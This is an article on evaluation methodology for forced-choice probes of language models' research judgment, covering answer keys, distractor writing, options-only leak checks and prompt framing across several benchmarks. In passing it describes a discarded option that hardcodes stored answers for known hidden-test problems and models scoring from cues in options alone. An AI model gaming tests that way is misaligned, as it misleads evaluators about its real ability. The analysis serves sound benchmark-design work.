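# Option order, wording and supplied alternatives in forced-choice tests of AI research judgment

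## What a forced-choice research probe asks, and what can distort the answer

A forced-choice research probe tests how a language model judges the next step in a piece of research. An evaluator describes a project to the model, offers a fixed set of directions, usually two, and requires the model to pick one. The ability being tested is often called "research taste", a scientist's judgment in choosing between directions before any result can settle the question. Researchers have begun to measure it because language models now work as agents that carry out long engineering and research tasks on their own, deciding along the way which hypothesis to test, which experiment to run and which line of work to drop.

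In a forced-choice probe, the *research situation* is what the model reads about the project, such as the experiments so far and their results. The *options* are the directions the model chooses from, and each has a *label*, typically a letter, that the model gives as its answer. The *keyed option* is the one the probe's makers count as better or as expected, and a *distractor* is a plausible rival they place beside it. The *framing* is the text around the options, which consists of the model's assigned role, the stated goal and the question. The result contains an artifact if the model's choice depends on anything other than the merits of the directions.

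Evaluators force a choice mainly because free text is hard to grade. An agent makes decisions when it writes a plan, but the plan may not list the alternatives or a standard for judging them. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a research decision as a recurring commitment that meets three conditions: an evaluator can pose it as a question about the state of the project, the answer has a fixed type (one choice from a list, for instance), and there is a defensible correct answer to score against. Offering two labeled options meets the first two conditions but not the third, which is the source of much of the difficulty with these probes.

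The format also takes little work to use, because graders check only one letter per question and nobody has to carry out either research direction to learn which one the model chooses.

A forced choice also tests a decision before its result is visible. An agent's success on a long task depends on its decisions, its execution and its environment. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Tasteful Agent* that a wrong decision often looks reasonable when the agent makes it, and that the harm shows only after the agent has used much of its budget. Forced-choice scores seem to carry information that success rates lack. The four best models in Pan and colleagues' comparison are within 4.0 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which agents fix real software problems, but are spread over 10.7 points on forced choices between directions. The comparison covers only eleven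 models, though, and the 95% interval around the overall correlation of 0.63 between the two sets of scores runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so it is weak evidence of how far the two abilities differ.

### One question and its weak points

Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a test of this type, the future-direction probe, from the future-work statements in recent machine-learning papers (*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*). One of its questions, abridged and paraphrased, is below.

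- Role: an AI research assistant that helps to decide the next direction of a running project and thinks step by step.
- Goal: build an environment, with datasets and benchmarks, in which search agents learn by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers) to answer scientific questions from biomedical papers.
- Finding 1: the trained agents beat models that only retrieve papers and answer from them. For models with 7 billion parameters the gain was 14.5 points on the project's own dataset and 9.3 on a standard biomedical benchmark.
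- Finding 2: automatically generated questions with checkable answers work as training data; the project produced 54,907 of them.
- Finding 3: the trained agents plan their queries, reason before they search, and verify answers that they already have.
- Finding 4: paraphrasing the questions makes them harder. The trained agent scored 57.2% on questions without paraphrase and 44.9% on paraphrased ones.
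- Question: Which research direction should this project pursue next?
- Option A: give the agents the tools and metadata that working scientists rely on, for example a way to follow citations and measures of how reliable a source is.
- Option B: let human experts approve, revise or redirect the agents' decisions, so that the system becomes more reliable and fits scientific practice better.

Option A is keyed as correct because the biomedical paper lists it as future work. Option B comes from another paper on a related subject.

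A model that answers A may have compared the two directions and judged better tools more useful than human supervision. It may also tend to pick the first option (position bias) or the letter A (label bias). Trehan and Chopra therefore ask every question twice, swapping the contents of A and B the second time, and count a model as agreeing with the authors only if it picks their direction both times. The swap reveals whether a model answers A regardless of content, but it cannot separate position bias from label bias, because the first option is always labeled A.

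The wording of the options can also distort the answer. In the original, the two options are almost equally long, at 22 and 24 words, but option B ends with a promised benefit and option A with examples of tools. A model that generally favors human oversight, or proposals that state their benefit, could pick B regardless of what the four findings were. To reduce such cues, Trehan and Chopra had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every direction as a single sentence in a standard style.

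Framing can also change the answer. The question is which direction the project *should* pursue, which calls for the model's own judgment. If the question were which direction the paper's authors *would* choose, the model would have to predict what people would do, and it could sensibly pick a different option from the same two.

The research situation given to the model under test is a selective summary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the goal and the findings from the paper, and the summary leaves out the team's skills, its budget and what rival groups are doing, all of which a real team would weigh. If it also omits the result that motivated the authors' plan, that plan looks arbitrary.

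Someone other than the model also chose the alternatives. Finding 4 shows a drop of more than twelve points when questions no longer share keywords with the papers. A researcher who read only this list might well want to work on that next, but neither option offers it. The model's answer shows which of the two directions it prefers when it has to pick one, but not whether it would have thought of either.

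Finally, the evaluator has to extract the answer from the response, which is usually trivial. But Pan and colleagues score any response without a readable letter as incorrect, and 459 of Grok 4.20 Reasoning's 1,004 responses had none. The model scored 15.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which probably reflects its answer format more than its judgment.

### Three probes

The future-direction probe consists of 80 pairs from 19 papers. Trehan and Chopra began with 41 papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models they meant to test, so the models were unlikely to have read them. The keyed option comes from a paper's own recommendations for future work, and the distractor comes from those of a similar paper, so both are directions that researchers actually proposed. Across eight models, agreement with the keyed option ranged from 45.0% for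 Llama 4 Maverick to 67.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Guessing would give 25%, since a guesser has to pick the keyed direction twice. With only 80 pairs, the margins are wide, and the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 56.6% to 76.8%.

Taste-Bench, by Pan and colleagues, has 502 questions taken from records of agents at work. Each question is a "decision fork", a point in a record where two directions were open. The model sees only the task and the log up to that point, then chooses a direction. Of the forks, 390 come from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. In 172 of them, two separate attempts at the same task went different ways and one did better. In the other 330, a single agent took one direction, hit a failure and recovered by taking another. The option scored as correct is the direction with the better recorded outcome, so labelling the questions doesn't require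 expert annotators.

In one research fork, an agent has to repair a language model whose table of word representations has been corrupted. Option A is to retrain only that table on text, and option B is to try many rescalings of it. In the recorded runs, retraining brought the model's error measure (lower is better) down to 7.38, while the best rescaling reached only 10.15, so A is the correct answer. A model must choose correctly with the options in both orders to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. Across the engineering and research forks, the best of fourteen models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, the average of 56.9% on engineering forks and 62.5% on research forks.

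Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), working with the AI company Anthropic, test in *TASTE* whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. TASTE is unrelated to Taste-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which run to 200 to 250 words each, far longer than the one-sentence options in the future-direction probe. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes a pair of proposals only if, after the discussion, one researcher reported strong confidence on both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the answer key. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60% of them, and Baig and colleagues estimate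 that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%. All the other models scored within the range that chance alone could produce. Guessing scores 50% on TASTE because it averages over the two option orders, whereas the other two probes require a correct answer in both. Partly for that reason, TASTE's 60% is not directly comparable with Taste-Bench's 59.7%.

### What a wrong answer means

On the future-direction probe, a model misses the key when it chooses a direction other than the one the paper's authors said they would take next. This may not be a mistake, because authors may plan around the equipment or people they have. Trehan and Chopra accept that a distractor could be the better direction, so they report "author alignment" rather than accuracy. In a small pilot, ten human participants answered questions on 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers (61.1%).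 On one pair, all five people who answered chose the distractor. For three of the 80 pairs, all eight models chose the distractor in both orders.

One question, for example, concerns a system that generates research ideas and carries them out. More than 90% of the ideas run successfully overall, but the rate is lower for complex ones. In its written reasons, Claude Opus 4.5 took the overall rate as a sign that execution was good enough, and it chose the distractor, which would improve the training objective. GPT-OSS 120B pointed to the complex ideas and chose the authors' plan, which would improve the part of the system that executes ideas. Both readings fit the evidence in the prompt, but only the second counts as agreement under the answer key.

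A wrong answer on Taste-Bench means that the model picked the direction that did worse when an agent tried it. This is a firmer standard because it rests on recorded results. Pan and colleagues asked two reviewers to check a sample of 100 questions after seeing summaries of what followed, and where the reviewers had a clear preference, 170 of their 172 judgments matched the key. This supports the key as a reading of the record, but it is weaker support for the claim that the model should have known the answer. Pan and colleagues define the better direction as the one with the higher expected outcome, but the label is based on recorded attempts, whose results also depend on luck and execution. In the forks that come from an agent's recovery, the second direction also benefited from whatever the agent learned from the first failure.

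A judge model sorted the forks by how much of what happened next an observer would need to see before the right choice became clear. The fourteen models averaged 62.3% on forks where a decisive fact was already in the log. They averaged 21.0%, worse than guessing, on the 69 forks where the choice became clear only after a completed check or further work. Some of the errors on those 69 forks were probably reasonable choices that turned out to be wrong.

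On TASTE, a model that gets a pair wrong disagrees with one researcher. The discussion and the confidence filter make that researcher's view more dependable than a first impression, but Baig and colleagues report that a single person supplied about 40% of the keys. Other researchers' scores agreed with the key on 77% of 85 pairs, using for each proposal a score drawn at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the key. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A fair share of a model's errors may therefore be answers that some experienced safety researcher would also have given.

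Discussion between the researchers also complicates the comparison of models with people. Before discussion, and without any filter on confidence, the researchers agreed about 53% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Under the copy of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the people had discussed their judgments and the models had not. The author who replied granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

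The answer key can also come from a rule. Zeng and colleagues used a program to generate the 2,000 research cases in their benchmark and compute the correct answer to each. An answer counts as wrong if it breaks the rule, whether or not the rule matches good research practice. In a check on 60 cases from an earlier version, a model that answered without seeing the key matched it on 15. On the current version, a very small model that Zeng and colleagues trained on the rules' answers scored 89.4%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without that training, scored 36.4%. The small model scored higher mostly because it had learned the rules, so the gap shouldn't be read as a difference in research judgment.

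## Writing the alternatives without giving the answer away

A probe needs an alternative to the keyed option that a competent researcher might choose, and good alternatives are hard to produce. A model can pick the keyed option without weighing the research situation if that option is more specific than the alternative, closer to the project's vocabulary, or more sensible-sounding. Such cues are leaks, and the ones a probe has to guard against depend largely on where its options come from.

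### Where the options come from

The distractors in the future-direction probe come from papers similar to the one that supplied the keyed option. To find those papers, Trehan and Chopra used the opening and closing parts of each paper in their pool to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related content close together. The future directions in the five closest papers became the candidate distractors.

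The weakness of this source is that only the keyed option belongs to the project in the prompt, so it may take up a method, a kind of data or a shortcoming that the findings also mention. The pool also started with only 41 papers, so the fifth-closest paper may not be very similar.

Taste-Bench avoids this problem because its two options are branches that agents took on the same task, but hindsight could bias how the options are described. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Pan and colleagues use to write the questions, reads the complete runs and their results before it describes the two directions. It could therefore describe the winner more carefully or include a detail that the agent learned only later. GPT-5.6 Sol also scores highest on the finished test, and if its wording does favor the winners, it may be the model most likely to pick up on those cues.

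In the 330 forks where an agent failed and then recovered, the losing option is always the one the agent chose first, so the correct answer is never the option that looked attractive to a capable model at the time. The fourteen models averaged 35.9% on engineering forks of this type and 58.1% on engineering forks from parallel attempts. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to the model having to recognize a mistake before the acting agent did. That is probably right, but a model that merely distrusted the obvious option would also score higher on these forks.

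Models may also judge directions better when a closely related model generated them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents produced the engineering runs, while Claude and DeepSeek agents produced the research runs. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 by 10.2 points on the engineering forks and trails it by 1.8 points on the research forks. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT-5.6 Sol may just be better at engineering, and the 1.8-point gap is only two questions out of 112.

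In TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in each pair before any researcher had scored them, so hindsight about which one won cannot have shaped the wording. Baig and colleagues also put every proposal through the same polishing step, in which a model expands it to 400–500 words and then compresses it to 200–250. Format and length therefore reveal little about which proposal won.

Before the scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each prompt in 20 batches of four, and a model grader kept the one it rated highest in each batch. A Claude agent, with some human feedback, then chose three of these 20, favoring those that resembled proposals by human researchers. This selection probably removed many of the differences in quality that models can detect, which may partly explain why most models score near chance on TASTE.

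TASTE's other weakness is that a proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so a model that happens to judge one frequent proposal correctly can earn several points for a single judgment. Without the cap of ten, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

The riskiest design would pair a direction written by a person with one invented by a model, because a test-taker could then tell them apart by style alone. None of the three probes does this.

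### Rules for the wording

Claude Sonnet 4.5 condenses each direction for the future-direction probe, keyed or distractor, into a single sentence. Its prompt bans the names of particular methods, datasets and benchmarks and requires their type or purpose instead. Naming the project's own method would immediately give away the keyed option. But the prompt also includes an instruction to keep the original terminology where possible, so a paper's general vocabulary can carry over into its keyed option.

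Trehan and Chopra then keep a distractor only if its word count is between 0.75 and 1.25 times that of the keyed option, so a 20-word keyed option can be paired with distractors of 15 to 25 words. This rule removes pairs where the right answer is twice as long as the distractor, but the keyed option could still be slightly longer in most of the 80 pairs. A model that always chose the longer option would then do well.

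Test writers can check whether option length gives away the answer by computing the score of a rule that uses only length. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this for 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Always choosing the longest option scored 27.8% and always choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1%, against 25% for guessing. Length revealed little about the answers in that exam, and most of what models extracted from the options came from other cues.

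Cues can also appear outside the text of the options. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of TasteBench, a test of craft judgment unrelated to Taste-Bench, with 250 pairs of posters, book covers, software designs and similar items. Some file names contained words that marked the better item, and a rule that used only the file names scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of such trivial rules next to those of the models. A research probe can have the same fault if identifiers from its construction reach the prompt.

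After the length filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each candidate distractor on two criteria. The distractor must differ in substance, not just wording, from all of the paper's own future directions. It must also be plausible, meaning relevant to the topic, compatible with the project's methods and not an obvious step backwards.

For this check, the judge receives the project's goal but not its findings, so it cannot detect a distractor that the findings have already answered. Trehan and Chopra also reviewed the questions by hand and dropped papers with fewer than two valid distractors. They acknowledge that using one model to extract, rewrite and judge the options can amplify its biases. In their pilot with people, participants declined to answer 13 of 108 times, and in six of those cases said the options did not make sense.

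Taste-Bench has stricter rules, as it needs them to hold back what the writer knows. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol include these:

- Write both options in parallel form, with the same range of length, the same amount of detail and the same tone.
- Use no evaluative words. The banned examples include "correctly", "mistakenly", "better", "should" and "properly".
- Leave out scores, test results and anything else learned after the fork. An agent's own prediction of its result also has to go if it makes one option look preferable, as when one option claims a lower error.
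- Keep an error message or file name out of the better option if that detail alone would identify it.
- Reject the fork if either option is a strawman, for example one that repeats a command that the log has just shown to fail.
- Reject the fork if someone could name the better option only after seeing the failure. The test is whether a competent engineer with the same log could have proposed it.

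GPT-5.6 Sol is also told to treat rejection as a correct and preferred result when the evidence is not clean. It proposed 4,657 candidate forks, of which 1,809 passed these rules.

### The options-only check

Even careful rules may fail to hide the answer, so Pan and colleagues test each pair of options. They show the two options, without the task or the log, to four judge models (Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3) and ask which one appears to be the better engineering decision. If all four pick the keyed option, they drop the question.

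One of the dropped questions concerned a program that uses GPT-3.5 to write solutions to programming problems and has to solve as many as possible on a hidden test set. Option A was to recognize three problems that the agent had already solved, return stored answers for those and return nothing for the rest. Option B was to keep the general program, which prompts GPT-3.5 with examples suited to each type of problem. All four judges chose B. Option A contains no evaluative word, but softer phrasing wouldn't have fixed the question because the plan is visibly bad. The only fix is to write a better alternative or drop the question.

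Testing a system on the answer options alone is an old check for multiple-choice tests. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) describes Aristo, a system that answers school science exams. When Aristo saw only the answer options, its scores fell a long way, which suggests that the exams could not easily be answered without the question. The paper also mentions crowdsourced tests that were easier to answer from the options alone, because the people who wrote the wrong answers relied on stock words such as "not".

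Newer models are better at finding the right answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the options beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and tests found no evidence that memorization was the reason. On a visual test with ten options per question, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy from the options alone, compared with 10% for guessing. It also suggests that the growing use of model-written options makes the problem worse.

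On Taste-Bench, the check removed 1,080 of the 1,809 questions that met the writing rules, or about 60%. If none of the questions had contained a cue, the four judges would have been guessing and would have removed about 113. A further filter, in which the judges read the full record and had to agree with the key, reduced the remaining 729 questions to 502.

Pan and colleagues report the judges' accuracy for one part of the test, the engineering forks from parallel attempts. The table shows how often each judge picked the keyed option when given only the two options, on the 562 proposed questions and on the 124 that were released.

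| Judge | Proposed questions | Released questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 63.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.0% | 59.7% |

The judges averaged 82% even though the proposed questions had passed every writing rule. Rules about tone and parallel wording do not stop models from guessing the answer. A probe with such rules but no options-only check, such as the future-direction probe, may have a similar problem. Trehan and Chopra reran some questions without the research goal, but left the findings in every version.

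### How much the check lets through

Suppose the judges in the four-judge rule err independently. On a question without cues, each judge is right half the time, so all four are right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, and the rule removes few good questions. If the options contain a cue strong enough for each judge to be right 80% of the time, all four are right with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the other 59% of these questions stay in the test. Even if each judge is right 90% of the time, 34% stay.

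Real judges probably don't err independently, since they learned from similar text and tend to respond to the same cues. If so, they will all be right together more often, and the check will catch more leaks than the calculation implies. The 59% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

The check keeps a question if even one of the four judges gets it wrong, so the weakest judge matters most. Llama 4 Maverick was wrong on about 65% of the released questions in the table. A judge with no cue would be right on 7 of 15 questions that pass the check (46.7%, below half because the check removes questions that every judge gets right). The other three judges are all above that level, and Llama 4 Maverick is well below it. This is what we would expect if the other three judges could guess a fair number of the released questions and Llama 4 Maverick could not. Dropping every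 question that at least three of the four judges get right would remove more of these, but it would also remove 5 in 16 questions that have no cue.

The judges are also older and weaker than the best models on the test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ovcharov measured how much that can matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of the Ukrainian exam questions from the options alone, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed those it got right at least five times, which left 8,128. From the options alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

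A habit of choosing one position can't explain that gap, because Ovcharov placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the results, so a model that ignored the content would score exactly 25%. Four of the eighteen models remained clearly above chance, led by GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 25 points above it. The others were within about three points. A filter built with a weak model therefore worked for most models but failed for the strongest ones, which evaluators usually care about most.

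The size of this effect may not carry over to research probes. A model can have learned the rules that a legal exam covers, and an option that misstates a statute is wrong whatever the question. Research directions are rarely wrong in that way. But options that describe them are also complete statements with their own content, which is the property Ovcharov holds responsible for the effect. On another legal test, where the options only refer back to the question (for instance "i and iii"), models that weren't shown the question scored at chance.

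### Questions that mislead

The check catches only wording that favours the right answer. If the wording makes the wrong option look better, the judges pick that option and the question passes. Filtering therefore leaves a set with a larger share of misleading questions. This happened with the Ukrainian exam, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance on the questions left after its own filtering.

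Ovcharov also tried rewriting the wrong answers, and accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, again below chance. Such a test is no safer than one whose options give away the answer, because a model can raise its score by avoiding whichever option looks right.

One response is to drop questions that all four judges get wrong, which would remove another 1 in 16 of the questions without cues. This is probably not worthwhile for a research probe. A test of research judgment should include directions that sound good and then fail, and the judges' errors don't show whether a question has a misleading phrase or an attractive but mistaken plan. Ovcharov keeps the questions that the filtering model always misses and treats a score below chance as a warning about the whole set, which seems the better policy here too.

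### When a right answer from the options is legitimate

A model that finds the keyed option without the research situation may have exploited a flaw in the options, or it may have inferred the question from them. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which bypasses the question. It could also work out that the other three do not break down, conclude that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason, which more or less answers the question.

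The toolkit separates the two by asking models to guess the missing question and having a judge model compare the guess with the original. The same method could work for a research probe. A model would see only the options and describe the project it thinks they came from, and the evaluator would check whether the description fits the actual project.

The line is harder to draw for research directions than for soda cans. In the Taste-Bench fork about the corrupted table of word representations, the options are to retrain the table or to try many rescalings of it. Someone who knows the field might favor retraining without reading the log, because rescaling repairs only one kind of damage. That reasoning is sound and gives the right answer. The log, if anything, favors rescaling, because the agent had just found that the corrupted values were smaller than normal by a fairly constant factor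 and suspected that someone had scaled them down. A model that ignored the log could have done better on this question than one that read it carefully.

In TASTE, the options contain nearly everything the model has to judge, since each one is a full proposal with its problem, questions and approach. Baig and colleagues leave out the prompt behind the proposals in half of their runs. A model that scores above chance from the options alone would therefore not be a concern in TASTE, but it would be in a probe meant to test judgment about a particular project, because the model could get the same score without knowing anything about the project.

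The most useful step is to run the options-only check on every tested model and report the result beside its main score. On Taste-Bench this would take 1,004 extra prompts per model, which would be short because the options have median lengths of 22 to 38 words. The check should be scored in the same way as the main test so that the two results are comparable. If a question counts only when the model is right in both orders, for example, guessing gives 25% with or without the research situation.

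Subtracting the options-only score from the main score would be a mistake, because a model that can answer from the options alone may not rely on them when it also has the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested twelve such models on a set of 820 questions and found that they did not. A high options-only score shows how much of the main score cues and general knowledge could explain, but they may explain far less. The main score on the questions that the model got wrong from the options alone is more informative. The options did not lead it to the keyed answer on those questions, so a correct answer must come from the research situation or from luck.

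### Closeness to the project

The options-only check removes the project, so it cannot detect a cue that lies in how closely an option matches the project. Trehan and Chopra looked for this cue by measuring how similar each option was to the research situation, once with embeddings and once by counting shared words. The keyed option was closer by the embedding measure in 64 of the 80 pairs. This is not surprising, because the project's own authors proposed the keyed direction.

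A rule that always picked the closer option by similarity would match the key on 80% of the pairs, while the best model reached 67.5%. By that standard, similarity is the best single predictor of the key reported for this probe. The paper concludes that similarity alone does not reliably tell the options apart, because the average difference (0.08) is small compared with its spread (0.09). But a model that follows similarity only has to identify which option is closer, however small the difference.

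The models evidently do not follow such a rule. Across the eight models, there were 169 cases in which a model picked the distractor in both orders, and 76.9% of them were on pairs where the keyed option was the closer one. That is about what one would see if similarity made no difference, since the keyed option is closer in 80% of all pairs. The models chose the distractor in both orders 25% of the time when the keyed option was closer and 30% of the time when the distractor was closer, a small difference in the expected direction.

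This evidence covers only the cases in which models disagreed with the authors. It doesn't show how often a model agreed with them because their direction sounded more like the project. Scoring the models only on the 16 pairs where the distractor was closer would help, but each pair would count for more than six percentage points, so the result would be very rough. A larger probe could choose its distractors so that the keyed option is closer in about half of the pairs. However, a good next step should relate to the findings, so some of the closeness is merit, and a builder who removes the difference completely may end up with distractors that fit the project better than the authors' own plan.

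## Framing the question around the options

Even when the options contain no hints about the answer, the framing can influence which one the model picks. In the future-direction probe, the framing consists of the role, the goal and the question, and Trehan and Chopra could have written each of them differently. The role implies a standard for judging the options. An assistant might favor whatever seems most useful to the project's owners, while a mentor might favor what a student could finish. A stated goal gives an advantage to whichever option sounds closest to it. The question sets the scale of the answer, since a "next move" suggests a smaller step than a "research direction". It also determines whether the model should report its own preference, the authors' or a particular expert's.

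Some probes include the criteria for a good direction, which can greatly affect scores. Baig and colleagues gave models the rubric that their human researchers had used. It includes definitions of each score from 1 to 5 and an instruction not to penalize details that a team could easily fix. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE with the rubric and 46% without it. Of the nineteen models, fifteen scored higher with the rubric and four lower. A probe that leaves out criteria its answer key depends on will understate what a model can do.

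### The rewording test

Trehan and Chopra checked how much their results depended on the framing by rerunning the 169 cases in which a model had picked the distractor in both orders, this time with altered prompts. One version dropped the role, another dropped the goal, and a third replaced the original question with "Which option is the better next move for this project?" The last version asked the model to predict the authors' choice. It covers only 157 cases because Trehan and Chopra no longer had access to Gemini 3 Pro.

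| Change to the prompt | Distractor again in both orders | Pick now depends on the order | Authors' direction in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role removed | 124 of 169 (73.4%) | 36 (21.3%) | 9 (5.3%) |
| Goal removed | 113 of 169 (66.9%) | 44 (26.0%) | 12 (7.1%) |
| Question reworded | 136 of 169 (80.5%) | 30 (17.8%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| Authors' choice asked for | 114 of 157 (72.6%) | 32 (20.4%) | 11 (7.0%) |

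Models were sensitive to different things. Without the goal, Gemini 3 Flash kept 9 of its 19 distractor picks, while GPT-5.2 Pro kept 19 of 24. Claude Opus 4.5 depended more on the role than on the goal, keeping 12 of 21 picks without the role and 15 of 21 without the goal.

Most picks stayed the same under every change, and most of the others became dependent on option order instead of switching to the authors' direction. Trehan and Chopra take this to mean that the prompt affects how consistent a choice is more than which option is chosen. That reading is reasonable, but the test provides little evidence for it.

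A pick switches to the authors' direction only if both answers change, one in each order, but it becomes order-dependent if just one changes. Suppose a model is unaffected by the new wording, but each of its answers has a 10% chance of changing from one run to the next. It would then keep 81% of its picks (0.9 × 0.9), become order-dependent on 18% and switch on 1%. The reworded question gave 80.5%, 17.8% and 1.8%, which is roughly what one would expect if the rewording had no effect.

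A 10% chance that an unchanged prompt gets a different answer when rerun is plausible. Trehan and Chopra's probe ran each prompt once at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers repeatable, but models often vary even then. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran unchanged prompts five times at a temperature close to zero and got identical judgments 89.8% of the time. Their models were grading text, not choosing research directions, so the figure may not carry over exactly. Trehan and Chopra report no rerun of their original prompt, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from ordinary run-to-run variation.

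The other three versions produced about two to three times as many switches as random slips would. The framing may have pulled models toward the authors' direction, or the models may have been nearly undecided on some pairs, because a model that chooses at random switches once for every two times it becomes order-dependent. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

Comparing the versions with one another is more informative, because run-to-run change should affect them all about equally. Removing the goal changed 56 picks and rewording the question changed 33, so the goal probably influences the choice. This evidence is limited, though, because the 169 cases come from only 45 pairs. Removing the goal also takes away information, so a model that changes its pick may be responding sensibly.

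The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Every rerun case started as a distractor pick in both orders, so a new prompt could only reduce the number of such picks. The rerun left out the 350 cases across the eight models in which a model had chosen the authors' direction both times, and the 121 in which the order had decided the pick. Removing the goal moved 12 picks to the authors' direction, but if it also moved 12 of the 350 (3.4%) the other way, the two changes would cancel out. The test therefore doesn't show whether changing the framing would raise or lower a model's score, or by how much.

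### A stated question that misleads

Each proposal in TASTE answers a motivating question. One such question is what research would help when benchmarks keep showing strong defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) but new attacks succeed in real use. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of the 92 pairs and different questions in the other 74. Baig and colleagues ran every pair both with and without the motivating questions shown, and looked closely at five models.

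| Model | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31% | 47% | 69% | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 22% | 39% | 52% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Average | 29% | 47% | 59% | 59% |

On pairs that share a question, hiding it raised the average by 17 points. On the other pairs it made no difference on average.

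The rubric for both the researchers and the models stated that every proposal answers its question well enough and that they should judge the content instead. The models often did not follow this instruction. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 mark the written justifications that rested mainly on how well a proposal answered the question. It marked 42% of justifications on same-question pairs and 5% on other pairs. When the question was hidden, it marked fewer than 10% for every model.

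The proposal that answers the question more directly can also be the more obvious one. In one recorded discussion, a researcher marked a proposal down because it only did what the question asked. If researchers often think this way, a model that favors direct answers will tend to pick the proposal they liked less, which would explain scores well below 50%.

The evidence is limited, though. With 18 pairs, a 17-point gain is about three pairs per model, and the five models probably make many of the same mistakes. Sixteen of the nineteen models improved when the question was hidden, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 67% to 50%, even though about half of its justifications had relied on the question. Hiding the question removed a misleading cue, but it only brought the five models up to about the level of guessing.

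A probe need not always hide the question or the goal. When models scored one proposal at a time, they did worse without the question. In the future-direction probe, the researchers surely had their own goal in mind when they planned their next step, so a model needs the goal to judge the options on the same footing. In TASTE, the researchers saw the question but were instructed to set it aside. A model that can't do the same is weak at following instructions, but this is little evidence about its judgment of research. Running the probe with and without the question and reporting the scores separately shows which problem a low score reflects. The headline TASTE figure averages the two scores and hides the difference.

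### Whose preference the question asks for

The version of the future-direction probe that asks for the authors' choice also changes the model's role to an assistant that predicts what the researchers behind the work would do next. With this version, GPT-5.2 Pro switched to the authors' direction in 5 of its 24 cases (20.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in 3 of its 21, together accounting for 8 of the 11 switches.

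One of Claude Opus 4.5's switches involved a scientific assistant made up of several agents. The system sends a task to the right agent 90% of the time and completes 97.5% of tasks on synthetic benchmarks. Its weakest part is a simulation agent, with 75% routing accuracy. The authors' next step was to build custom software for coordinating the agents, with closer links to scientific computing systems. The distractor was to find stronger constraints that keep agents on course through long, repetitive tasks.

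Under the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the distractor. It argued that 90% accuracy per step gives only about a 35% chance of getting through ten steps, so the system had to become reliable on long tasks before anyone extended it. When asked to predict the authors' choice, it picked the coordination software, arguing that the authors had reported the 75% figure as the weakness and hadn't reported trouble with long tasks. Both arguments draw on the same findings, but the original prompt led the model to work out what could go wrong later, while the prediction prompt led it to look for what the authors had noticed.

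GPT-5.2 Pro had switched at most once under each of the other three versions, so its five switches in 24 cases (20.8%) suggest that it can separate the direction it prefers from the one it expects the authors to take. With so few cases, however, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 40%. The reruns again covered only distractor picks, so they can't show whether a model asked to predict would also abandon the authors' direction on pairs where it had originally chosen it.

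TASTE offers a fuller comparison because Baig and colleagues ran the whole test under both kinds of prompt. The "predict this expert" prompt asks the model to predict which proposal a particular researcher scored higher after discussion, without using its own taste. It also describes the researchers' backgrounds and how they recorded their scores. The "use your own judgment" prompt casts the model as an expert mentor and asks which project is stronger. Both prompts include the rubric.

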